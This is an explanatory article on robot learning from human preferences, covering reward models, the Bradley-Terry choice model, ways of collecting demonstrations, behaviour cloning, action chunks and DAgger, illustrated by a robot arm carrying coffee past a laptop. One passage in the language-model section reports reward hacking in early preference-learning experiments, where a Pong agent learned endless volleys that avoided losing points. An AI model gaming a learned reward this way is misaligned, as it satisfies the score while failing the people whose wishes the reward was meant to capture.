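# How robots learn human preferences from demonstrations and behaviour data

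## What a robot has to learn from people

Research on robot learning from human preferences, which combines robotics and machine learning, aims to build robots that learn their objectives from people's behaviour. A person might show the robot a task, choose the better of two attempts, push its arm aside or press the stop button. An engineer could instead write the objective as a formula, but for most work in homes and workplaces nobody knows how to do that well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. People can tell a good scrambled egg from a bad one, but it is far from clear how to write a function of the robot's sensor readings that can.

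A robot arm might have to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. The direct route passes over the laptop and takes 4 seconds, while the way around it takes 6. These timings are illustrative, but researchers have used similar scenes. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a real arm that had to learn to avoid passing above a laptop and, in another task, to keep a cup upright. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu simulated an arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person.

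### Result, manner and taste

When a robot moves a cup to the far end of a desk, people want the cup to arrive still full. They also care how fast the arm moves, what it passes over, and how close it comes to anyone sitting there. People's preferences also differ. One laptop owner would gladly wait two more seconds for the arm to go around the laptop, while another, who has closed the lid and has a meeting to get to, would prefer the faster route.

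*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler distinction, between the task (what the robot should do) and the style (how it should do it). "Style" here covers both manner and personal taste, but it is useful to separate them because they require different data. Nearly everybody objects to coffee on a keyboard, so a robot can learn that from anyone. *TacStyle* also gives the example of a patient in physical rehabilitation, who may prefer gentle guidance or firm support, and only that patient can show the robot which.

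Robotics researchers have mostly measured results, usually as a success rate. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) examined about 2,300 recordings of real robots and found that 38.9% of successful attempts involved a harmful event such as a collision or a spill, a repeated try at some step, or both. This share should not be taken as a general rate, because several of the 23 sources exist to document failures. People also don't always mind these flaws. When human evaluators had judged two successful attempts equally good, a score that deducts points for harm and retries matched that tie only 35% of the time, compared with 83% for a score based only on progress.

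A robot can complete a task without doing it the way a person wants. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated household tasks whose instructions include an extra preference, such as keeping clear of one area while putting a mug on the table. The strongest of the six robot policies they tested, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about motion, but its average score for satisfying the preference was 24.4%, on a scale that gives partial credit. Further training on demonstrations of the preferred motion raised that score to 85% in the scenes used for training, which shows that the policy could learn the preferences there but had not learned them from its earlier training.

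A robot that works around people has to learn what speed and distance they find comfortable. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) sent a wheeled robot head-on towards 32 volunteers in a hallway. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who met it at 1.4 metres per second rated their comfort at 4.04 on average, and those who met it at 2.8 metres per second at 3.56. Comfort fell sharply when the robot came within about half a metre. Half a metre may not work as a rule for other robots, because *SensHRPS* (2025) reports that the distance people prefer varies with a robot's size, direction of movement and social role.

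The volunteers also disagreed with one another. Within each speed group, the ratings had a standard deviation of around one point, about twice the gap between the two groups' averages. Jafari and colleagues interpret this spread as a sign of consistent individual differences. Researchers in assistive robotics have long seen the same pattern. According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), assistive tasks often have objective goals, but differences over how to reach them can noticeably change how efficiently a person and a robot work together.

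### State, action, policy, trajectory, reward

To learn any of this, a robot needs the problem in mathematical form. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formulation. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the angles of the arm's joints, the position and tilt of the cup, and the position of the laptop. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as moving its joints at a set of speeds for the next tenth of a second. Each action leads to a new state, with some randomness. A real robot rarely has the full state, so it works from observations such as camera images.

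The *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at the task. At ten actions a second, the direct route is a trajectory of 40 steps and the detour is one of 60.

The *reward* is a number that scores behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to make it as large as possible. For the cup, a simple reward is

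reward = −w_t × seconds − w_l × crossings

where "crossings" counts how often the cup passes over the laptop. The weights w_t and w_l express how much a person minds a second of waiting and a crossing. With w_t = 1 and w_l = 3, the direct route scores −4 − 3 = −7 and the detour scores −6, so the detour is better. For the owner with the closed lid, w_l may be 1. The direct route then scores −5 and wins. The tipping point lies at w_l = 2, where one crossing costs as much as the two seconds it saves. A difference in taste has become a difference in one number.

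The formula has no term for spilling, tilting the cup or the person at the desk, so a policy trained on it would graze that person's sleeve if doing so saved a tenth of a second. Merker and colleagues use four terms for their coffee scene, which are still a designer's guess at what matters: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to the person and how upright the cup stays.

Many current robots run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers start from a network that already relates images to text, trained on web data, and train it further on robot trajectories. The term came in with Google DeepMind's RT-2, according to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, whose survey writes such a policy as

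π(A_t | o_t), with o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t] and A_t = [a_t, a_(t+1), …, a_(t+H−1)]

At time t, the policy receives images I_t, the instruction ℓ_t and the robot's joint readings q_t. It returns an *action chunk*, a sequence of H actions, which the arm carries out before or while the network computes the next chunk. Chunks let a network that runs only a few times a second control an arm that needs dozens of commands a second.

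That expression contains no reward. By default, developers adapt a VLA to a new robot by training it to reproduce recorded actions, so it can learn what the people in the recordings cared about only from what they did. An instruction such as "bring the coffee to the other side" leaves out the laptop.

### How people choose

People's choices don't always match their preferences. Someone who minds a crossing three times as much as a second of waiting should always pick the detour, but may sometimes choose otherwise because they look away, misjudge a clip or feel hurried that morning. When two annotators judged the same 200 pairs of robot attempts for Navasardyan and colleagues, they agreed on 88% of them.

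The usual way to allow for this is the *noisy choice model*: people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For an option c from a set of options,

P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) / sum over all options c′ of exp(β × R(c′))

Here R is the total reward of an option, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the exponential. If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within a certain margin of the best, this formula is the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions.

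With two options and β = 1 the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians had devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

For the cup, a person with weights 1 and 3 scores the detour −6 and the direct route −7, so they choose the detour with probability 1/(1 + e^−1) = 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Doubling both weights has the same effect as doubling β, so a robot that sees only choices cannot distinguish how strongly someone cares from how consistently they choose. This is one of several ambiguities in inferred rewards.

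A robot can use the model in reverse to infer the weights from a person's choices. Suppose it knows that w_t = 1 and considers w_l = 3 and w_l = 1 equally likely. A person picks the detour with probability 0.73 if w_l = 3 and 0.27 if w_l = 1. After seeing the person choose the detour once, the robot should assign a probability of 0.73 to w_l = 3, and after three such choices in a row, 0.95. A *reward model* is a network trained to predict the reward from human judgements or other data. When it learns from comparisons, it uses the same logic, but with millions of adjustable numbers instead of one weight. Training changes those numbers until the predicted choice probabilities fit the recorded choices.

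The model is convenient but somewhat underestimates human error. It predicts almost no mistakes when one option is far better, but a distracted rater can press the wrong button on any pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which would lower the 0.73 to 0.71 and cap the probability of choosing the better option at 0.95, however obvious the choice.

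Inattention misleads a robot more when it affects only one aspect of the task. Merker and colleagues observe that people teaching a robot attend to some features and neglect others, so they give each feature its own β. If the person with weights 1 and 3 attends only to time, the laptop drops out of the comparison, the scores become −4 and −6, and they choose the detour with probability 0.12. A robot that assumed full attention would wrongly infer that this person hardly cares about the laptop, and more answers of the same kind would only increase its confidence.

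### What people give the robot to learn from

People supply evidence about their preferences in several forms, and in the cup scene they would look like this:

- Demonstrations: a person performs the task or steers the arm through it, along the detour.
- Comparisons: a person watches both routes and says which is better, overall or in a named respect such as safety.
- Corrections: the arm heads for the laptop and a person nudges it sideways, or tells it to go around.
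- Interventions: a person takes over the controls in the middle of an attempt, steers the cup back to a safe path and lets the robot continue.
- Success labels: someone marks whether the cup arrived full.
- Logs: the robot's owner has stored trajectories of any quality, from people or from earlier policies, often without anyone's verdict on them.

Success labels and comparisons give the robot different information about what people prefer. A success label rates both routes the same, so it gives no information about w_l, however many labels the robot collects. A comparison shows directly which of the two routes a person prefers, but it covers only those two.

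Jeon and colleagues showed that many kinds of feedback fit the noisy choice model once the person's options are specified. In a comparison, the person chooses between the options on the screen, while in a demonstration they choose among all the trajectories they could have performed. This large set of alternatives makes a single demonstration very informative, but also risky to interpret, because nobody observes the set and the designer has to assume it. If a lamp blocked the way around the laptop, a demonstration of the direct route is weak evidence of how the demonstrator feels about laptops. Pressing the stop button also fits the model. The person could have let the arm carry on but preferred that it freeze, so the frozen trajectory probably has the higher reward.

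Developers increasingly combine sources. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes agents that started with demonstrations and received comparisons during training. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a recent robot training method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions. Its developers have applied it to folding laundry and making espresso.

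### The link to language models

Preference learning is best known from chatbots, whose training follows a fairly settled sequence. Developers first pretrain a network to predict text, then train it to imitate good answers written by people. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, typically in the Bradley-Terry form. Finally, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a higher reward) pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the *reference policy*, the model as it stood before preference training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the penalty at every token, or word fragment, to keep the model from over-optimizing the reward model. Direct preference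 optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference training as now one of three parts of the work after pretraining, between the imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

The comparison step predates its use on text. Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011, and Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. Their method was meant for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as the gait of a robot with many joints and a non-human body. Raters watched two clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picked the better one. A network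 learned a reward function from their choices while the policy trained on that reward and produced new clips to compare. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human answers performed close to those trained on the true reward. With 900 answers, given in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed.

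The same experiments produced an early case of *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores high on the learned reward but isn't what people wanted. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its volleys repeated endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this, because raters saw the odd behaviour as it emerged and could rate it lower.

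Christiano and colleagues could use this arrangement because trial and error in a simulator is much easier to get than human attention. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. A physical arm practises in real time, and while it is still learning to move around the laptop, it will spill coffee that someone has to clean up.

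## Collecting demonstrations and checking that they show what people want

A demonstration spares the robot much of that spilling, because the person steering the arm already knows to keep the cup level and go around the laptop. Developers therefore usually start with demonstrations. They have to decide whom to record, how to record them, how many recordings they need and which ones to discard. They also rely on the easily overlooked assumption that people show the robot what they want it to do.

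### Ways to record a demonstration

In *teleoperation*, a person moves a set of controls and the robot follows. One cheap arrangement uses two similar arms. The operator moves the "leader" by hand, and the "follower" copies its joint angles while cameras film the scene. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) sees the major benefit as data that closely match what the robot can physically do, because they come from the machine that will use them.

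Teleoperation is expensive because every hour of data ties up a robot and an operator. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the gripper is touching and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of what they record is useful for training. An operator who can't feel the coffee moving in a cup may carry it very slowly, and the recording won't show whether anyone wanted the arm to move that slowly.

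A person can also guide the robot's arm through the task by hand, which is called *kinesthetic teaching*. This lets them feel the arm's weight and its contact with objects, but their hands appear in the camera images and the motion tends to be uneven. *An Overview of Selected Approaches in Modern Learning from Demonstration* (Azadeh, 2025) describes an arm that learned to scoop coffee beans from one bowl to another from five hand-guided demonstrations. Although the demonstrations were jerky, the learned motion was smooth and spilled nothing, but it poured fewer beans.

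A teacher can record a whole movement or only *keyframes*, a few poses that the robot connects by itself. Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues compared the two methods in a study with 34 people and concluded that they complement each other. Keyframes leave out the tremor of the teacher's hand, but also the pace and path between poses. With the cup, keyframes at the start, beside the laptop and at the far end would preserve the detour but not its speed. If the teacher forgot the middle keyframe, the robot might move the cup straight over the keyboard.

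Some methods record people without using a robot. *Characterizing Input Methods* (2019) describes a user study of tongs with built-in sensors, which a person uses to do the task directly. The tongs are meant to keep the person's movements natural and efficient while closely matching what a robot can do. Video of people doing chores needs no special tool, and it captures their normal speed and how much room they leave one another. But it contains no robot actions, so a developer has to estimate where the hands were and then find robot joint movements with the same effect. Video also doesn't directly show how hard the fingers squeezed an object.

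Cars are an easier case. A human driver and a driving policy operate the same steering, throttle and brakes, so ordinary trips can serve as demonstrations. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) took some of its measures of driving style from an analysis of 8,667 lane changes that 16 commuters made over 23,949 miles. Logs like these record how people drive when they aren't trying to teach a robot, but not why they drive that way. Someone who follows the car ahead closely may like short gaps, or may be late for work.

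### How many demonstrations a task needs

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested this on a physical arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations with a leader arm. Cowling set 25 aside and trained four policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of the rest, with each larger set containing all the smaller ones. The policies made 1,340 scored attempts, including those in some side experiments.

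Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned the task without earlier robot training. ACT outputs chunks of 100 actions, while Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a chunk. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, are VLAs that had already trained on data from other robots. The table gives success rates for all four policies, based on 40 attempts per entry, except for Diffusion Policy, which had between 20 and 50.

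| Demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy (idle openings removed) | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 with 100. With 12, the gripper usually closed beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball in most attempts but often lost its grip, and with 100 it reached the ball in 59 of 60 attempts. Pretraining made π0.5 much more successful with few demonstrations, but the model stopped improving after 25. Most of its remaining failures came from poor grasps or from knocking the ball away.

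More data may not have stopped helping π0.5. Cowling trained each policy for the same number of steps on every set, so each moment in the 200-demonstration set appeared in training about one-seventeenth as often as each moment in the 12-demonstration set. Longer training might have raised the flat part of the curve. ACT's lead over π0.5 at 100 and 200 demonstrations is also small enough to be due to chance.

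The way a developer adapts a pretrained policy can matter more than the number of demonstrations. Cowling first trained only small add-on components of π0.5, amounting to 0.07% of its weights, and the arm succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. Cowling then used the same demonstrations to train the whole part of the network that produces actions, and the arm succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts. The first method may have just needed different settings, since one model scored 5 out of 10 when Cowling raised its learning rate tenfold.

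Cowling advises adapting a pretrained policy when there are fewer than about 50 demonstrations, and trying ACT as a baseline when there are 100 or more. This advice is only a starting point, because it comes from one task, one arm and one operator, and all ten test layouts were within the area that the demonstrations covered. For new places and objects, Cowling cites Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that variety matters more than the number of demonstrations in each setting. By that reasoning, 20 demonstrations on each of ten desks should teach a robot more about avoiding laptops than 200 on one desk.

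These numbers only concern the result, so they don't tell a developer how many demonstrations a robot needs to learn somebody's preferred manner.

### Whose demonstrations to use, and which to keep

Cowling's 200 demonstrations add up to about 57 minutes, while large datasets are thousands of times longer. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released ABC-130K, a dataset of 134,806 teleoperated recordings totalling 3,553 hours. The recordings show an inexpensive two-armed robot doing 195 tasks, such as folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets. Each task has about 690 recordings on average, though some have far more data than others, and the average recording lasts about a minute and a half. AgiBot-World, an earlier dataset for two-armed robots, has 3,000 hours but uses a robot that costs $30,000.

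For 1,552 of those hours, ABC-130K also has labels that divide each recording into described steps. These labels record what the operator was doing at each point, but not whether anybody liked the way it was done. This matters because the operators often aren't the people the robot will serve. Potter describes data collection factories full of people who do nothing but teleoperate robots. These operators can show a robot how to carry a cup, but they can't know how a particular laptop owner feels about the route it takes.

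A single demonstrator gives a policy consistent examples to copy, but those examples include that person's habits. Many demonstrators cover more ways of doing the task, but the developer needs to know who made which recording. ABC-130K includes an anonymous identifier for each operator. Without identifiers, nobody can later tell whether a mix of cautious and hasty demonstrations came from different people or from the same person on different days.

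Developers also have to remove recordings, or parts of them, that would teach the robot useless behaviour. Cowling's operator typically waited about three seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy learned to wait too, and the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut these opening pauses, which made up 17% of all frames, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts.

The length of an action chunk may explain part of this. Diffusion Policy predicted 48 actions at a time, or 1.6 seconds of movement. This is shorter than the typical wait, so at the start of most demonstrations it learned to stay still for the whole chunk. ACT's 3.3-second chunks usually included the first movement, and ACT never froze. But π0.5 never froze either, although its chunks were about as short as Diffusion Policy's, so something else must also matter. Whatever the cause, idle time is easy to cut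 out. Cowling notes that OpenVLA, another VLA, also froze until its developers filtered out actions close to zero.

In *Learning from Successful and Failed Demonstrations via Optimization*, Hertel and Ahmadzadeh (2021) use failed demonstrations, which people who teach robots usually discard or replace. The teacher labels each demonstration as a success or a failure, and the robot uses both groups to work out a new motion. For example, a demonstration in which a cup tips while above a keyboard could show the robot what to avoid.

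Sorting demonstrations by success won't remove unwanted behaviour from the successful ones. In the recordings that Navasardyan and colleagues examined, more than a third of the successful demonstrations involved harm or retries. Some filters can even remove the demonstrations that show the preference. A developer who kept only the fastest demonstrations of the cup task would keep the 4-second route over the laptop and discard the 6-second detour. Removing idle time also needs care, because although a pause before the arm first moves doesn't show what people want, a pause while somebody reaches across the desk may be exactly what the robot should learn. Some developers now filter recordings with learned reward models, so the filter's quality depends on the quality of the reward.

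### Do people demonstrate what they prefer?

Basu and colleagues tested the common idea that a self-driving car should copy its owner's driving. They had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers didn't tell the students that one style was their own, and they changed the scenery, reordered the situations and smoothed the steering to keep them from recognising it. They asked the students how much they would like each style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own. The researchers also scored how defensive each style was, using measures such as speed in turns and distance to the car ahead.

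On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one of four test situations. In each situation, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which style that was. These students might well have said that a car should drive like them, but a car that copied their driving might then have used a style they liked less.

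The study was small, and its statistical test counted each student's choices in different situations as separate observations, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.012 suggests. The preference for caution was statistically significant in only two of the four situations. In another, where a car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, the students on average chose a less defensive style than their own. One student, unknowingly watching a replay of their own driving, said it left more room than they probably would have. The simulator gave no sense of motion, which may have affected how fast the ride felt.

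In 2026, Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera reported experiments on the same question with a robot arm and household tasks. A robot that imitates a person may have conflicting objectives. For example, if it smooths out a movement, it may stray further from the path the person showed it. The *Pareto front* is the set of motions for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Hertel and colleagues offered people motions from this set, so every choice involved a trade-off. They first tested the approach with 10 people and a limited number of options, then had 20 people explore the options for several tasks through a graphical interface.

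In *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, according to a summary by its publisher, ELSP, people first demonstrated a task, such as putting dishes in a dishwasher. Over several rounds of interaction, the robot estimated how they wanted it done. They then demonstrated another task, such as closing the dishwasher, and the robot tried to reuse the preference it had learned from the first.

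Preferences differed between people and between tasks. The smoothness people wanted, for instance, differed significantly between tasks, so a robot can't safely apply the preferences it learns from someone in the dishes task to the door task. Hertel and colleagues did find some general trends, including a desire for smooth motion. Participants wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had themselves. This suggests that a robot could smooth its motion by default, then ask people about their other preferences.

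Part of this gap may come from how people demonstrate rather than from what they prefer. Azadeh shows demonstrations of a writing task that are unintentionally jagged. People who move smoothly in everyday life but jerkily when demonstrating for a robot may only want it to move the way they normally do. The finding is therefore better evidence about copying demonstrations than about whether people like human-like motion. The study also tested only short tasks with a robot arm, not longer chores or humanoid robots.

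### Why demonstrations and preferences differ

The controls are an obvious cause. An operator who steers a gripper with a keyboard, or can't feel what it touches, produces motion they would never choose. Better equipment can help, and so can smoothing the recording afterwards, as long as the smoothing doesn't change the result, which may have happened with the coffee beans.

Limited skill is harder to fix. Someone might want the cup to travel in one even sweep but be unable to steer the arm that way, however good the controls are. Practice or a more skilled operator can help, though a different operator may have different preferences. Researchers have also developed ways to infer a reward from imperfect demonstrations, but these methods have to assume what kind of mistakes people make.

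Recordings can include habits that people didn't choose to demonstrate. The wait at the start of Cowling's demonstrations is one example, and everyday driving probably includes many others. People can't easily correct habits they don't know they have, and many of the students in the driving study couldn't recognise their own driving style.

People may also want different things in different roles. A driver knows when the car is about to brake, while a passenger only feels it happen. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. The same person might steer a robot arm quickly past their own elbow but want it to move much more slowly by itself. Better controls or more practice won't fix this mismatch, because the demonstration can accurately record what the person wanted as an operator.

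### Three ways to check

A developer can check a demonstration by replaying it to the person who made it. The design of the driving study works well for this. The developer waits a while, mixes the recording with others without saying whose it is, and puts the person in the role they will have when the robot is in use. For the cup, the person would sit at the desk while the arm goes past. It helps to ask separately which motion they prefer and which looks most like their own, since people may assume that the one they like is theirs. A replay can show that something is wrong, but not what the person would have liked instead.

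To find that out, the developer can ask the person to compare the demonstration with an altered version, such as one that is slower or stays further from the laptop. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a test in which 15 people taught a robot in two ways, with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They rated the robot higher when it had learned from the combination. However, they demonstrated the task with a keyboard, and comparisons might add less when people have better controls.

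Comparisons can also show people options that they hadn't considered. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019), people set rules for where and how a robot could move while it carried materials around an industrial facility. When the robot proposed alternatives, nearly all of them accepted some and so revised their original rules. These revisions substantially improved the robot's performance and made different users' rules more alike. Some of the initial disagreement evidently arose because users didn't know how much each rule would worsen the robot's performance.

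The third check is to measure how far demonstrators agree. Several people perform the same task in the same scene, more than once each, and the developer compares the differences between people with the differences between each person's own attempts. A standard measure is the intraclass correlation:

agreement within a person = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance between people's typical behaviour, and V_within is the variance between repeated attempts by the same person. Suppose one laptop owner steers the cup past the laptop at 18, 20 and 22 centimetres, and another at 38, 40 and 42. Each person's attempts have a variance of 4, so V_within is 4. The two averages, 20 and 40, have a variance of 200. Subtracting the part of that 200 expected from chance (4 divided by 3 attempts) leaves a V_between of about 199, and the result is 0.98. Almost all the variation is between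 the two people, so a policy that copied the average of 30 centimetres would match neither of them.

If the first owner's distances were 10, 20 and 30 centimetres and the second's were 15, 25 and 35, the result would be zero. Each owner's distances vary so much that the difference between their averages could easily be chance, so there is no reason yet to train separate policies. A developer could use the operator identifiers in a large dataset such as ABC-130K to do a similar calculation, but would have to match the scenes first, because the objects and starting positions vary within each task.

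A high score doesn't prove that people have different preferences, because habits and clumsiness can be just as consistent. The two owners would still need to watch and compare other routes. If they then settled on similar distances, as many of Wilde's users did with their rules, the robot could use one policy for both.

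## Copying demonstrations directly

The most direct way to use a demonstration is to copy it. *Behaviour cloning* does this by using supervised learning to train a policy to output the demonstrated actions. It requires no reward and no practice on a physical robot. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method to 1964. Developers still use it to train most large robot policies.

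### The training loss

The developer first splits every recording into pairs, each with an observation o and the action a that the person took. The 6-second detour around the laptop gives 60 pairs. Training then adjusts the network to bring its output π(o) close to a, often by minimizing the squared error:

loss = average of ‖π(o) − a‖² over all pairs

A policy that outputs probabilities usually minimizes the *log loss*, −log π(a | o), which is small when the policy gives the recorded action a high probability. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same loss. Neither formula includes the result of the attempt, and a one-centimetre error beside the laptop counts the same as one over empty desk.

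Squared error works badly when people do the task in two different ways. Suppose the laptop is in the middle of the desk, and half the demonstrations pass 30 centimetres to the left of its centre and half 30 centimetres to the right. If the policy always passes on the right, its squared error is 0 on half the pairs and 3,600 on the others, an average of 1,800. If it aims for the middle, the error is 900 on every pair. The policy therefore learns to carry the cup straight over the laptop, which no demonstrator did.

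### Diffusion and flow matching

A policy can avoid this average by learning a range of possible actions and picking one. Diffusion Policy, one of the four policies Cowling tested, can do this because it starts from different random noise each time. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) reports an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks.

*Flow matching* is a closely related method that many recent VLAs use. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, set out its training in a few steps. Take a recorded action a and some random noise z, choose a number t between 0 and 1, and blend the two:

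blend = t × a + (1 − t) × z

The network takes the observation, the blend and t as input and learns to predict the direction from noise to action, a − z. To act, the robot draws new noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until it reaches an action. Most of these experiments use nine steps.

This training also uses squared error, but it can preserve both routes. At first the blend is almost all noise, so the predicted direction points to the middle. Once the blend contains less noise, a value on the left is very unlikely to have come from a right-hand demonstration, so the predicted direction turns left.

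Pan and colleagues tested whether this ability explains why flow policies do well, and found that it mostly doesn't. They gave ordinary squared-error policies the same networks as flow policies and compared the two on 28 benchmarks. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a few tasks, which required high precision. Even in situations with two equally good routes, the actions sampled from the flow policies formed a single cluster. In a tool-hanging task, they replaced each sampled action with an average over 64 samples. Success fell only from 80% to 76%, whereas averaging across two distinct routes should have reduced it drastically.

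This is probably because two demonstrations rarely start from nearly identical observations, so a network can fit both by switching routes in response to small differences in the scene. The advantage of flow policies on precise tasks seems to come from refining the action in stages, with some noise during training. A two-stage policy that refined actions this way without learning a range of actions performed about as well.

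This helps success rates more than it helps with learning preferences. A policy could learn to go left whenever the cup starts a centimetre further left, even though no demonstrator chose a route for that reason.

### Action chunks

Most current policies also output chunks of several actions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, measured how much this helps. Compared with choosing one action at a time, chunking raised the success rate from 68.9% to 89.2% on a set of 90 simulated tasks, and from 19.8% to 88.7% on another set of ten tasks.

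Part of the explanation is that people pause. In one task, demonstrators stopped for several steps with the gripper at a drawer handle before pulling. Suppose the pause always lasts ten steps. A policy whose only input is the current image has no record of how long it has waited. Ten of the eleven recorded actions at that point are "wait", so it waits with probability 10/11 at every step. It pulls without pausing 9% of the time, and 15% of the time it is still waiting after 20 steps. A long enough chunk can contain the whole pause and the pull that follows. Chunks should also help a robot learn to wait while somebody reaches across the desk.

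Many researchers thought that chunks worked by keeping consecutive actions consistent. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with a policy that chose a single action at each step, based on an observation from several steps earlier. It succeeded in 94% of attempts on the 90 tasks, so consistency within a chunk wasn't necessary there. But on the tool-hanging task it succeeded in only 51.6%, against 75.2% with chunks. The researchers attribute the rest of the benefit to the way a chunking policy learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages, which works like combining several models. When they used a random delay at every step, success on tool hanging rose to 71.8%.

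### Why small errors grow

Older observations can help because a cloned policy gradually moves away from the situations covered by its demonstrations. If the arm drifts two centimetres towards the laptop and no demonstration passed through that spot, the policy has no example of how to get back, and its next action may take the arm further off course. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the damage. Let ε be the policy's average error rate on the states in the demonstrations, let T be the number of steps in an attempt, and suppose that a bad step carries a penalty of at most 1.

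1. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the attempt is therefore at most ε added up over T steps, or εT.
2. After that mistake, the policy may reach states that no demonstration covers. In the worst case, every remaining step goes wrong, and there can be up to T of them.
3. The expected extra cost is at most εT × T = εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the robot has about a 0.1 chance of making a mistake, which can ruin up to 100 steps. The expected number of ruined steps is therefore about 10 if mistakes happen right at the start, and about 5 if they are spread evenly over the attempt.

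Now suppose ε is the error rate on the states the policy itself visits. Going off course no longer raises the error rate, so the expected number of mistakes is εT, or 0.1.

This second figure assumes that each mistake adds only one step's worth of cost. Ross and colleagues' general bound is uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After a two-centimetre drift, an expert could return to the path in a few steps, so u is small. But an expert cannot undo a coffee spill on a keyboard, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again.

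### DAgger

To get the lower error, the policy has to train on the states it visits. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), does this in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

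The researchers tried this in a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers, with a human expert supplying the correct steering. Plain cloning didn't improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were much alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert could then show them what to do.

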